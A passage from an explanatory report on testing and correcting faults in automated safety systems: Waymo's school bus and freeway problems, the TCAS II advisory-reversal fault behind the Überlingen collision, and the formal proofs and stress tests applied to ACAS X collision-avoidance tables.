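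The number of encounters matters because testing can easily miss a rare fault before release and miss it again when checking the fix. If the August software drove on in one of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, Waymo would need 2,995 independent encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software fails less often. A simulator could supply that many within hours, but its buses, children and remote assistants would have to behave like real ones.

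In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, counts two failed fixes for the school bus problem and asks how anyone outside a company can be confident the next time it announces a fix. He also points out that Waymo had alternatives to relying on the update. The Austin school district had asked it to suspend operations while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. It could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking information to avoid the buses.

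Koopman's question is reasonable, but waiting for complete evidence also has a cost if the cars are much safer than the drivers they replace.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area, covering the period up to June 2026. The table gives the crash reductions Waymo reports and approximate numbers of crashes calculated from them.

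| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes are too few to measure the rate precisely, but luck alone can't explain the gap. Allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found a similar reduction, with 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

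The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while crashes per million miles fell.

The analysis counts every crash of the given severity that involves a Waymo, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with a benchmark for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo does the analysis itself, but the crash data come from reports that companies must submit to NHTSA. Waymo (2025) also provides downloadable crash and mileage data, so other researchers can repeat much of the calculation.

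The human benchmark is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes. Many people don't report minor crashes, and one study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes are missing from official figures. Serious injuries are harder to overlook, so the 95% figure probably depends less on correcting for underreporting. The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is likely to be smaller.

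Two other limits matter more for the faults described above. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have changed any number in the table, and neither would a near miss with a child getting off a bus. In a separate case, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating.

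The low crash rate supports keeping the cars on city streets, where the evidence for it was gathered over hundreds of millions of miles, but it gives little reason to let them drive through freeway construction zones, where workers are on foot and the same fault has returned after a correction. In line with this, California's order lets Waymo keep carrying passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, but bars its driverless cars from freeways until the company demonstrates "effective corrective actions". The DMV has not said publicly how many construction zones the cars must handle correctly to meet that condition.

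## TCAS II and the advice it failed to reverse

Waymo's fleet drives so much that a rare software fault can come to light within weeks, but faults in an aircraft collision avoidance system can stay hidden for longer because the system seldom has to act. TCAS II, the type of TCAS that both warns pilots about another aircraft and tells them how to avoid it, has been compulsory since the end of 1993 for American airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. Version 7.0 could reverse an instruction, for example from "climb" to "descend", if the crew of another TCAS-equipped aircraft did not cooperate. In some encounters it failed to do so when a reversal might have prevented a collision.

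European analysts reported this fault in April 2000. It probably contributed to a near collision over Japan in 2001 and to a collision over Germany in 2002 that killed 71 people, although human errors started both events.

### How TCAS II chooses an instruction

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, devices that reply with the aircraft's identity and altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance and height, and estimates tau, the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

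tau = distance / closing speed

When two airliners approach head-on, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile every second. When they are 6.25 nautical miles apart, tau is 25 seconds.

TCAS first draws the crew's attention to the other aircraft with a traffic advisory. If tau then falls below a threshold and the two aircraft look likely to be close in altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Chludzinski (1999), in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*, puts the typical threshold at 25 to 30 seconds. All the instructions are vertical, so TCAS II never tells a pilot to turn.

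TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by predicting the result of each, assuming that its own pilot will comply. Simulations usually assume that a pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. Suppose two aircraft flying level at the same altitude are 25 seconds from colliding when TCAS tells one of them to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. After the pilot's reaction time and about 3 seconds of acceleration, that aircraft gains 25 ft every second, and it is about 460 ft higher by the time they pass. If the other aircraft descends in the same way, they pass about 920 ft apart. If the other pilot ignores TCAS and stays level, they still pass about 460 ft apart. But if the other aircraft climbs in the same way, they collide.

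The two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend. Each aircraft's transponder has an identifying number, called an address. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the lower address keeps its selection and the other switches.

Version 6.04a, which American airliners had to carry from the end of 1994, could not reverse its advisories once two aircraft had coordinated them. Its designers had assumed that pilots would follow the advisories, but in practice some did not. Version 7.0 therefore allowed one reversal per encounter between two TCAS-equipped aircraft, mainly to protect a crew that followed its advisory when the other crew did not.

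### Two million encounters and two kinds of pilot

Before version 7.0 entered service, a technical centre of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) simulated about two million encounters between pairs of aircraft, and Lincoln Laboratory analysed the results. The encounters belonged to 20 classes based on tracks that American radars had recorded before TCAS existed. In ten of the 20 classes, the aircraft would cross in altitude without TCAS.

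The encounters were deliberately harder than those in normal traffic. Aircraft climbed or descended at up to 5,000 ft per minute and began their manoeuvres 20 or 25 seconds before closest approach, just as TCAS was choosing an instruction. The analysis also assumed that the aircraft would pass with no horizontal distance between them, so only vertical separation could prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

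In one of these encounters, the outcome depends heavily on the TCAS version and how altitudes are rounded. An aircraft descending at 5,000 ft per minute levels off while another, until then level, starts to descend. Without TCAS they would pass 750 ft apart. Version 6.04a reduces this to 145 ft. Version 7.0, with altitudes rounded to 100 ft, gives similar instructions at first but reverses them six seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft pass 2 ft apart. With altitudes rounded to 25 ft, the same version gives better instructions about ten seconds earlier, and the aircraft pass 1,373 ft apart.

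The simulations exposed serious defects in the new reversals early enough to correct them. In an early release, two aircraft could keep reversing until they ran out of time. The engineers then limited reversals to one per encounter, and in May 1997 the standards committee approved a release with this limit. But in one of the most common classes of encounter, all 87 reversals in that release reduced the separation, and 68 ended in an NMAC. After another revision, 815 of the 856 reversals in the same class increased the separation, and 6 ended in an NMAC.

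Chludzinski plotted all the remaining near mid-air collisions in which both pilots had followed TCAS's advice and sorted them into 17 groups. Chludzinski judged each group either unlikely to occur in real traffic or impossible to fix.

It gives much less space to pilots who did not comply. In a separate set of simulations, one pilot ignored TCAS and flew on as planned. The engineers counted the NMACs in each class but did not study them individually. The counts looked good. In one class, the share of encounters in which TCAS induced an NMAC fell from 5.13% with version 6.04a to 0.35%.

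The comparison with version 6.04a set a low standard, because that version could not reverse a coordinated advisory at all. Version 7.0 could do much better on average and still fail to reverse in one situation. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, says that limits on time and money restricted the detailed analysis to pilots who complied, so it could not have found the fault. The simulations also included no pilots who responded to an advisory by doing the opposite, although a pilot who ignored the advisory might already have been going the wrong way.

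### Both aircraft descend

Analysts working for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, began a three-year study of version 7.0 in January 2000. Their first paper, that April, described the problem they called SA01.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and TCAS tells the first pilot to descend and the second to climb. The second pilot descends instead, perhaps because an air traffic controller has just ordered it. Both aircraft then descend at about the same rate and stay within 100 ft of each other vertically. The best remedy is to tell the first pilot to climb, since the second aircraft is already descending.

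Version 7.0 might not reverse the advisories, or might reverse them too late. If the second aircraft had the lower transponder address, its TCAS unit had priority, which could prevent the first aircraft's unit from reversing. The second aircraft's unit kept its "climb" advisory as long as it calculated that climbing would solve the problem. That calculation assumed the pilot would climb, even though the aircraft was descending. The logic also required more than a minimal vertical separation for a reversal, and two aircraft descending together might never have that much.

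Part of the reversal logic relied on pilots obeying advisories, even though the feature existed because they sometimes don't. A related form of SA01 affected encounters with an aircraft that had no working TCAS and so received no advisory.

The analysts' proposals came too late for version 7.0. According to the 2009 report, the FAA had closed its TCAS programme office after releasing that version, and the American standards committee disbanded in 2001. This left no clear way to introduce a correction until the committee met again in April 2004.

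### Yaizu and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, nine months after the analysts' paper, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 approached each other near Yaizu in Japan. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but told the 747 instead. TCAS then told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain continued to descend and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. The 747 narrowly avoided the DC-10 with a violent last-second manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

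The same pattern led to a collision on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were both flying at 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany. German investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
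| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS instructions |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS never reversed its advice. Eight seconds before the collision, it was still advising the Tupolev's crew to climb, although their aircraft had been descending for about half a minute.

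Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar conclude in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that a reversal might have avoided both accidents. This is plausible because in each case one crew was following TCAS and the other was already descending. A reversal would have changed the first crew's instruction to a climb and required no change from the other crew. It would have had to come early enough, though, because an aircraft in a steep descent takes several seconds to start climbing.

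TCAS did not create either conflict. At Überlingen, one controller was working two positions while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on the controller's screen. The investigators concluded that the immediate causes were the controller noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew descending against their TCAS advisory. They also found that the rules on whether to follow TCAS or a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory.

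Pilots disobeyed advisories often enough that a safety system had to allow for it. When Lincoln Laboratory monitored traffic around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly to their advisories, and a relatively high share moved in the opposite direction. Training and clearer rules were needed, but it was not enough to argue that version 7.0 was sound and that the crews should have obeyed it.

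### An estimate based on two events

Zeitlin and colleagues list 12 known SA01 incidents from the end of 2000 to about 2006, eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Monitoring programmes detected most of them, and every programme set up to look for such events found some. As with the school bus violations that Austin's cameras recorded, the known incidents are probably a small part of the total.

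To estimate the true rate, a European team used the records of one major airline. Its aircraft experienced two SA01 events between April 2001 and May 2002, in about 423,000 flight hours, which gives a rate of 4.7 per million flight hours. Most such events end without a collision. The team put the probability of a collision at 0.0046 per event, so the collision rate would be

4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0046 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

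European airspace had about 12.5 million flight hours a year, so this rate implies a collision roughly every four years. The rate is about 22 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition, which is one per billion flight hours. The estimate does not include Überlingen, which happened a month after the period ended.

With only two events to go on, the team's 95% confidence interval for the event rate is wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million flight hours. Assuming the same probability of collision per event, that range corresponds to between about one collision every 30 years and one a year.

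The interval is wide, but even its lower end, about 2.6 collisions per billion flight hours, is above the limit. The airline's records therefore supported a correction, although they could not show how often collisions would occur.

### The correction in version 7.1

Version 7.1 changes the reversal logic in two ways. Each TCAS unit now monitors whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If the aircraft is not, the unit bases its predictions on the actual vertical speed instead of assuming compliance. The unit would then predict that a Tupolev descending against a "climb" advisory will keep descending, which makes a reversal more likely. Version 7.1 also relaxes the requirement for a minimum vertical separation before a reversal.

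Version 7.1 also replaces the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old advisory always called for a slower climb or descent, but the wording did not specify this, and monitoring in Europe showed that several pilots had climbed or descended faster instead.

The FAA's technical centre and Lincoln Laboratory ran version 7.1 through 8.4 million encounters designed to test its limits. This time the detailed analysis included encounters in which pilots ignored their advisories. The table compares the two versions in encounters that ended in an NMAC with only one of them.

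| Situation | NMAC only with version 7.0 | NMAC only with version 7.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The correction made TCAS slightly worse when both crews comply. In most of the 23 new NMACs, TCAS told an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 ft per minute to go the other way. While the aircraft slowed its climb or descent, its pilot appeared to be disobeying, so TCAS reversed the advisory unnecessarily. The 2009 report calls this acceptable because such vertical speeds are rare and nearly all of the 23 cases also required a combination of equipment that few aircraft would have.

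Using a model of ordinary American traffic, Espindle and colleagues estimated that if one pilot in every encounter ignored TCAS, upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 would prevent 187 NMACs per billion flight hours and cause 6.3 new ones. Zeitlin and colleagues tested the new reversal logic without the new wording in a European model. They found that keeping the old logic was safer only if pilots complied with more than about 99% of their advisories. Such compliance looks unrealistic given the monitoring results.

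The new reversal logic barely changed the risk ratio, which is the NMAC rate with TCAS divided by the rate without it. With one pilot ignoring TCAS, the ratio fell from 9.85% to 9.61% in the American model. In a model built specifically around SA01 encounters, the new logic reduced the probability of an NMAC by 46%, but by only about 24% at the lowest altitudes, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach and leave little time to detect that a pilot is disobeying. Because SA01 encounters are such a small share of all encounters, an evaluator who looked only at the overall risk ratio might have concluded that the upgrade wasn't worthwhile.

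The correction also left some risk. Zeitlin and colleagues expect SA01 to cause collisions at 30% to 50% of the earlier rate once the correction is made. That would reduce the estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 7 to 11 collisions per billion flight hours, still well above one per billion, though the original estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be much lower.

The analysts could not correct one related problem. In simulations, TCAS sometimes reversed an advisory just before closest approach and caused an NMAC although both pilots had complied. Chludzinski's 1999 report had already described similar encounters as one of its 17 groups. The designers of a proposed correction withdrew it because it made other encounters worse and because nobody had seen the problem in real flights. Withdrawing it was sensible, since it didn't work, but the lack of real cases was weak evidence that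 the problem would not occur in flight. SA01 had also appeared in European simulations before monitoring found it in real flights.

European rules required airliners to carry version 7.1 by December 2015, more than 15 years after the analysts' first paper.

TCAS still prevents most NMACs. In the American model, version 7.1 prevents 98.4% of them when both aircraft have it and both crews comply, about 90% when one crew ignores it, and about 88% when the other aircraft has no TCAS. Under an international guideline, for every 100 NMACs that would happen without TCAS, it should resolve at least 90 and induce no more than 2. Version 7.1 easily meets both limits when both crews comply, resolving nearly 99 and inducing about 0.3. When one crew ignores it, it resolves nearly 95 but induces about 4.3, which is more than the guideline allows.

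### A deliberate limit near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died, according to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The jet's TCAS II worked as designed. It gave the crew a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory, because TCAS II withholds resolution advisories within about 1,000 ft of the ground. The aircraft collided at about 300 ft. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

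Such a limit makes sense because an aircraft following an instruction to descend could hit the ground, and a crew about to land has little room for a sudden manoeuvre. Aircraft near airports also routinely pass close to each other, so many advisories there would be needless, and pilots who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones.

SA01 differed from the altitude limit, which was a design choice that anyone planning traffic near an airport could take into account. The designers wanted version 7.0 to reverse its advice when a crew disobeyed, and wrongly believed that it would do so when needed. Controllers and airlines did not know about this weakness, so they could not prepare for it. More testing of TCAS against its specification would not have revealed a fault at Washington, because the specification called for no resolution advisory there.

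A known limit is still dangerous when the other protections fail, as they did at Washington. The investigators found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, had not acted on data that showed a growing risk of collision, and had relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) adds that the controller was handling two combined positions and gave neither crew a safety alert. The helicopter was flying above its permitted altitude, and the Army had not trained its pilots on how inaccurate an altimeter can be.

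The favourable figures for TCAS do not cover a jet on its final approach. The stress tests of version 7.1 included no encounters below 1,000 ft, and the traffic model behind the 98.4% figure starts at about that height.

A deliberate limit can also be in the wrong place. The investigators listed the limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft among the factors that contributed to the accident. They concluded that two versions of TCAS's successor, ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xr for helicopters, could have significantly reduced the risk of collision.

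## ACAS X tables checked by proof and by stress testing

ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, the two systems named in the Washington report, belong to a family called ACAS X. The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009 to replace TCAS II, which was written as a long list of rules. For ACAS X, engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then calculates the best advisory for every situation and stores it in a table.

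In simulations, ACAS X results in fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than TCAS and gives about half as many alerts. Two groups, one using mathematical proof and the other reinforcement learning, searched prototypes of ACAS X for situations in which its advice was dangerous, and both found some.

### How a computer fills the table

TCAS's rules are hard to change because each one affects the others. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

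The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that the emergency braking study used. A state describes the encounter at one moment, including the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time left and any advisory already in force. The actions are to issue an advisory or give no alert. Pilots may respond late and the other aircraft may manoeuvre, so for each state and action the model gives the probability of each state that might follow.

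The designers also assign costs. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe a large cost for an NMAC, a small one for an alert, and further costs for reversing or strengthening an advisory. The best action in a state s is the one with the lowest expected total cost:

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

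Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and J(s′) is the expected cost from there on. Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where the costs are known, and works back one time step at a time. This covers every possible course of the encounter without listing them all. For the 2012 prototype, the calculation took about ten minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 MB.

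In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second and looks up the cost of each action. Because the sensors are imperfect, it averages these costs over several possible states, weighting each state by its probability.

### Why the cheapest action can end in a near collision

An example with invented numbers shows what such a table can contain. One aircraft is flying level, 500 ft above another. An NMAC carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 20. In 999 of 1,000 such encounters the lower aircraft stays level, and in the remaining encounter it suddenly climbs hard.

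The calculation starts with the later decision. If the lower aircraft is already climbing, an alert costs 20 and still leaves a 40% chance of an NMAC, because the pilot needs time to respond. The expected cost is 20 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,020. Without an alert, the chance is 90% and the expected cost is 9,000, so the table contains an alert. If the lower aircraft has stayed level, no alert is needed and the cost is zero.

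Suppose that at the earlier decision, before the lower aircraft has done anything, an alert would certainly prevent an NMAC. The alert has a cost of 20, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.001 × 4,020 = 4.02, so the table contains "no alert". This is correct for these costs, but one encounter in 2,500 will end in an NMAC that an early alert would have prevented.

The designers could avoid this by raising the penalty for an NMAC above about 50,000, but pilots would then receive an alert in all 1,000 encounters, when only one needed it. TCAS already gives many unnecessary alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations, more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of all recorded American alerts involved aircraft deliberately flying 500 ft apart in altitude.

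The answer also depends on the probabilities. If lower aircraft actually climb in 5 of 1,000 encounters, the cost of waiting is 20.1, and "no alert" is the wrong entry even under the designers' own costs. The model behind the 2012 prototype had a gap of this kind because the designers had not included approaches to parallel runways. The prototype gave aircraft on those approaches 38% more advisories than TCAS did. The designers later planned a separate table for them, called ACAS Xo.

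Choosing the penalties took much longer than computing the table. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic. The team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty for advisories that differed greatly from the aircraft's current vertical speed. The ninth version issued 28% fewer of these disruptive alerts than TCAS. Its risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS in the same simulations.

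### Proving where an advisory is safe

A risk ratio doesn't identify the states in which the table gives bad advice. Checking the whole system by proof was not feasible because the table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead proves where each advisory is safe, without using the table, and then compares the table's advice with the result.

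Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more. The pilot has to accelerate upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that speed. The slowest permitted response gives the lowest permitted path. If the aircraft's vertical speed is v, its target speed is u and its acceleration is a, its height gain after t seconds on this path is

y(t) = vt + at²/2 until it reaches the target speed, and

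y(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

Every pilot who complies stays on or above this path. If the other aircraft starts at horizontal distance r and relative height h, and the two close at speed c, the climb is safe if at every moment t

|r − ct| > 500 ft or h < y(t) − 100 ft.

In other words, the other aircraft is always either outside the horizontal NMAC distance or more than 100 ft below the path. This version of the formula assumes that the other aircraft is flying level. If it is climbing or descending, v and u are speeds relative to it.

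Suppose two airliners in level flight at the same altitude approach head-on at 1,500 ft per second. One needs about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 ft once it starts to respond, so it has to start when they are more than about 8,800 ft apart. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and stays level until then, the distance rises to about 16,300 ft. The proof for delayed responses is stricter because it allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

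The danger zone can be narrower for encounters from other directions. For example, if the aircraft would pass each other with a sideways offset of 300 ft, the 500 ft in the condition becomes √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft.

The group proved these conditions in the same logic as the highway controller's stopping condition and derived equivalent formulas that a computer can check quickly for a given state. The ACAS X proof required hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for deriving such formulas automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) presents ways to transfer a proof to a modified system by proving facts about the change, which could help when a design goes through many versions.

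### 648 billion states

The 2015 comparison covered 4,461,600 head-on states in a prototype table called run 12 and assumed that pilots respond immediately. The table's advice failed the safety condition in 44,306 of these states, or 1.0% (the paper prints 1.2%). A different advisory would have met the condition in 32,782 of the failures, but no advisory could have met it in the other 11,524.

The group then checked the next prototype, run 13, much more thoroughly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) tested all 648 billion combinations of values stored in the tables, under 16 assumptions about pilots' delays and accelerations. This took about eight days on ten 48-core computers.

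The stricter of their two standards requires the first advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it for the rest of the encounter. They applied it only to states with no advisory in force. But ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, so they also proved conditions for "safeable" advice, which one later advisory can still correct.

| | Run 12, first advisory only | Run 13, first advisory only | Run 13, one correction allowed |
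| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States checked | 4.46 million | about 196 billion | 648 billion |
| Advice fails, another advisory passes | 32,782 (0.7%) | about 15 billion (8%) | 32 to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) |
| No advisory passes | 11,524 (0.3%) | 10 to 13 billion (5% to 7%) | 11 to 14 billion (1.7% to 2.2%) |

The ranges in the last two columns reflect the different assumptions about pilots. As with the highway controller's counterexamples, these percentages are not the probability of a failure in use. The second check included many more states, some with the aircraft already very close to each other, so the rise from 0.7% to 8% does not show that run 13 was worse than run 12.

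Some of the failures are also harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. But the group checked only the stored states, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, and assumed perfect sensors. They describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

### A "do not climb" advisory that leads to a near collision

One counterexample appeared in both prototypes. The two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 ft per second. The other is 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft per second.

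If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft cross in altitude after about 10 seconds, while they are still about 1,900 ft apart horizontally. The climbing aircraft then passes 560 ft above the other. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If its pilot obeys immediately, the climbing aircraft gains another 68 ft and levels off after about 4 seconds. The other aircraft keeps descending and is only 32 ft higher when they meet.

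ACAS X could still correct this by changing its advice within the 20 seconds. The developers had found the same behaviour independently in simulations and were already working on it.

In another state from run 13, no such correction is possible. The other aircraft is 300 ft above and 1,500 ft away, and is descending at 3,000 ft per minute. The aircraft with ACAS X is descending at 2,000 ft per minute, and the table's advisory is to maintain that descent. The strongest descent advisory available later is 2,500 ft per minute, so the other aircraft still catches up. If the pilot responds to the first advisory after 5 seconds and to the next after 7, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent avoids an NMAC. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided it.

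### When the other pilot also manoeuvres

These proofs assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line, although its pilot may turn, level off or follow an advisory from another system. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently. The first player tries to avoid an NMAC, while the second can change vertical speed, or in one model the horizontal closing speed, within fixed limits.

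A proof in this setting shows that the first player has a winning strategy, a way to avoid an NMAC whatever the second player does. The second player doesn't have to be hostile, since a confused pilot can make the same moves. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft that keeps following.

The earlier proofs hold however the pilot using ACAS X complies with a safe advisory. The game proofs cover much more realistic encounters, but a winning strategy shows only that a suitable manoeuvre exists at each point, and the pilot still has to fly it.

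### Searching for the most probable failure

The proofs give all states equal weight, but a designer also needs to know which failures are likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for the most probable path to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). They worked on the official validation of ACAS X and tested prototypes supplied by the FAA.

In the simulator, the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres would normally be drawn at random from a statistical model of American air traffic, but a reinforcement learning program selects them instead. The program receives a large reward for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) or, if there is none, a penalty equal to the miss distance. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the selected manoeuvre's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so among paths that end in an NMAC, the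 total reward is highest for the most probable one.

The group could not read the internal state of ACAS X, which the FAA had supplied as a compiled program, so they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, the search can return to a promising point and try a different continuation.

The group searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per encounter, they found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters. The program searched for the most awkward manoeuvres, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison on a four-core laptop, the search found more NMACs as computing time increased, while random simulation found none in the same time.

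In one encounter, ACAS X issued a climb advisory, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The climb therefore began from below the other aircraft and brought the two closer together. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late to prevent the NMAC. In other NMACs, an aircraft suddenly dived towards another that was about to pass safely, or a pilot moved hard against the advisory before complying. Lee and colleagues judged these cases extremely unlikely in real flying.

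They took one failure with three aircraft more seriously. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, so an aircraft between two others can receive conflicting messages. Normally the middle aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In this case all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same vertical speed, so they came together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

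### Encounters that TCAS handles better

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS version 7.1 side by side and searched for encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision with only one of them. For each system, they searched 2,700 starting situations for paths where only that system failed, and kept the ten best paths from each situation. They found 28 paths where only ACAS X failed, from 10 starting situations, and 39 where only TCAS failed, from 22.

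Some of the 28 failures occur because ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. This avoids many needless alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one example, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 ft per second. TCAS alerted both crews early enough to prevent an NMAC, but ACAS X did not.

ACAS X is still safer on average. Lee and colleagues quote these results from simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory:

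| Set of encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS 7.1 | NMAC probability, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American traffic model, 6 million | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| Larger safety test set, 75 million | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| SA01 encounters, 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

ACAS Xa also gave 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals. Its safety improved most on SA01, the failure to reverse an advisory. The safety gains on the two larger sets were much smaller than the 59% that Holland and colleagues reported for a prototype in 2013. The figures are not directly comparable because the versions and encounters differ, but the later ones are the better guide to the design that became a standard.

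### How far the developers' answer goes

The developers accept that some near mid-air collisions (NMACs) will remain because sensors are imperfect, pilots need time to respond, and a system that alerted early enough for every sudden dive would alert constantly. This reasoning is strong for states in which no advisory works. It is reasonable for the sudden dive, which the system could handle only by also warning thousands of crews who are in no danger.

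It does not justify the "do not climb" advisory, which created a danger in an encounter that had been safe. The developers treated that case as a defect to correct, and both research groups reported their findings to the developers. The published counterexamples come from prototypes, so they do not show that the finished system has the same faults.

Any judgement that a failure is rare depends on the traffic model, as the risk ratios for TCAS do. Lee and colleagues think the model overstates the risk from the sudden dive, because it leaves out the traffic advisories that warn crews beforehand. The model could also understate other risks if traffic changes.

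Both searches also assumed that pilots follow their advisories after a limited delay, so neither covered a crew that keeps flying the wrong way, as one did at Überlingen. The designers Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer addressed pilot response separately in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. They noted that a table optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when they don't, and extended the method to uncertain responses. The SA01 results suggest that ACAS X is safer than TCAS when pilots disobey advisories, at least on average.

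### Standards and use

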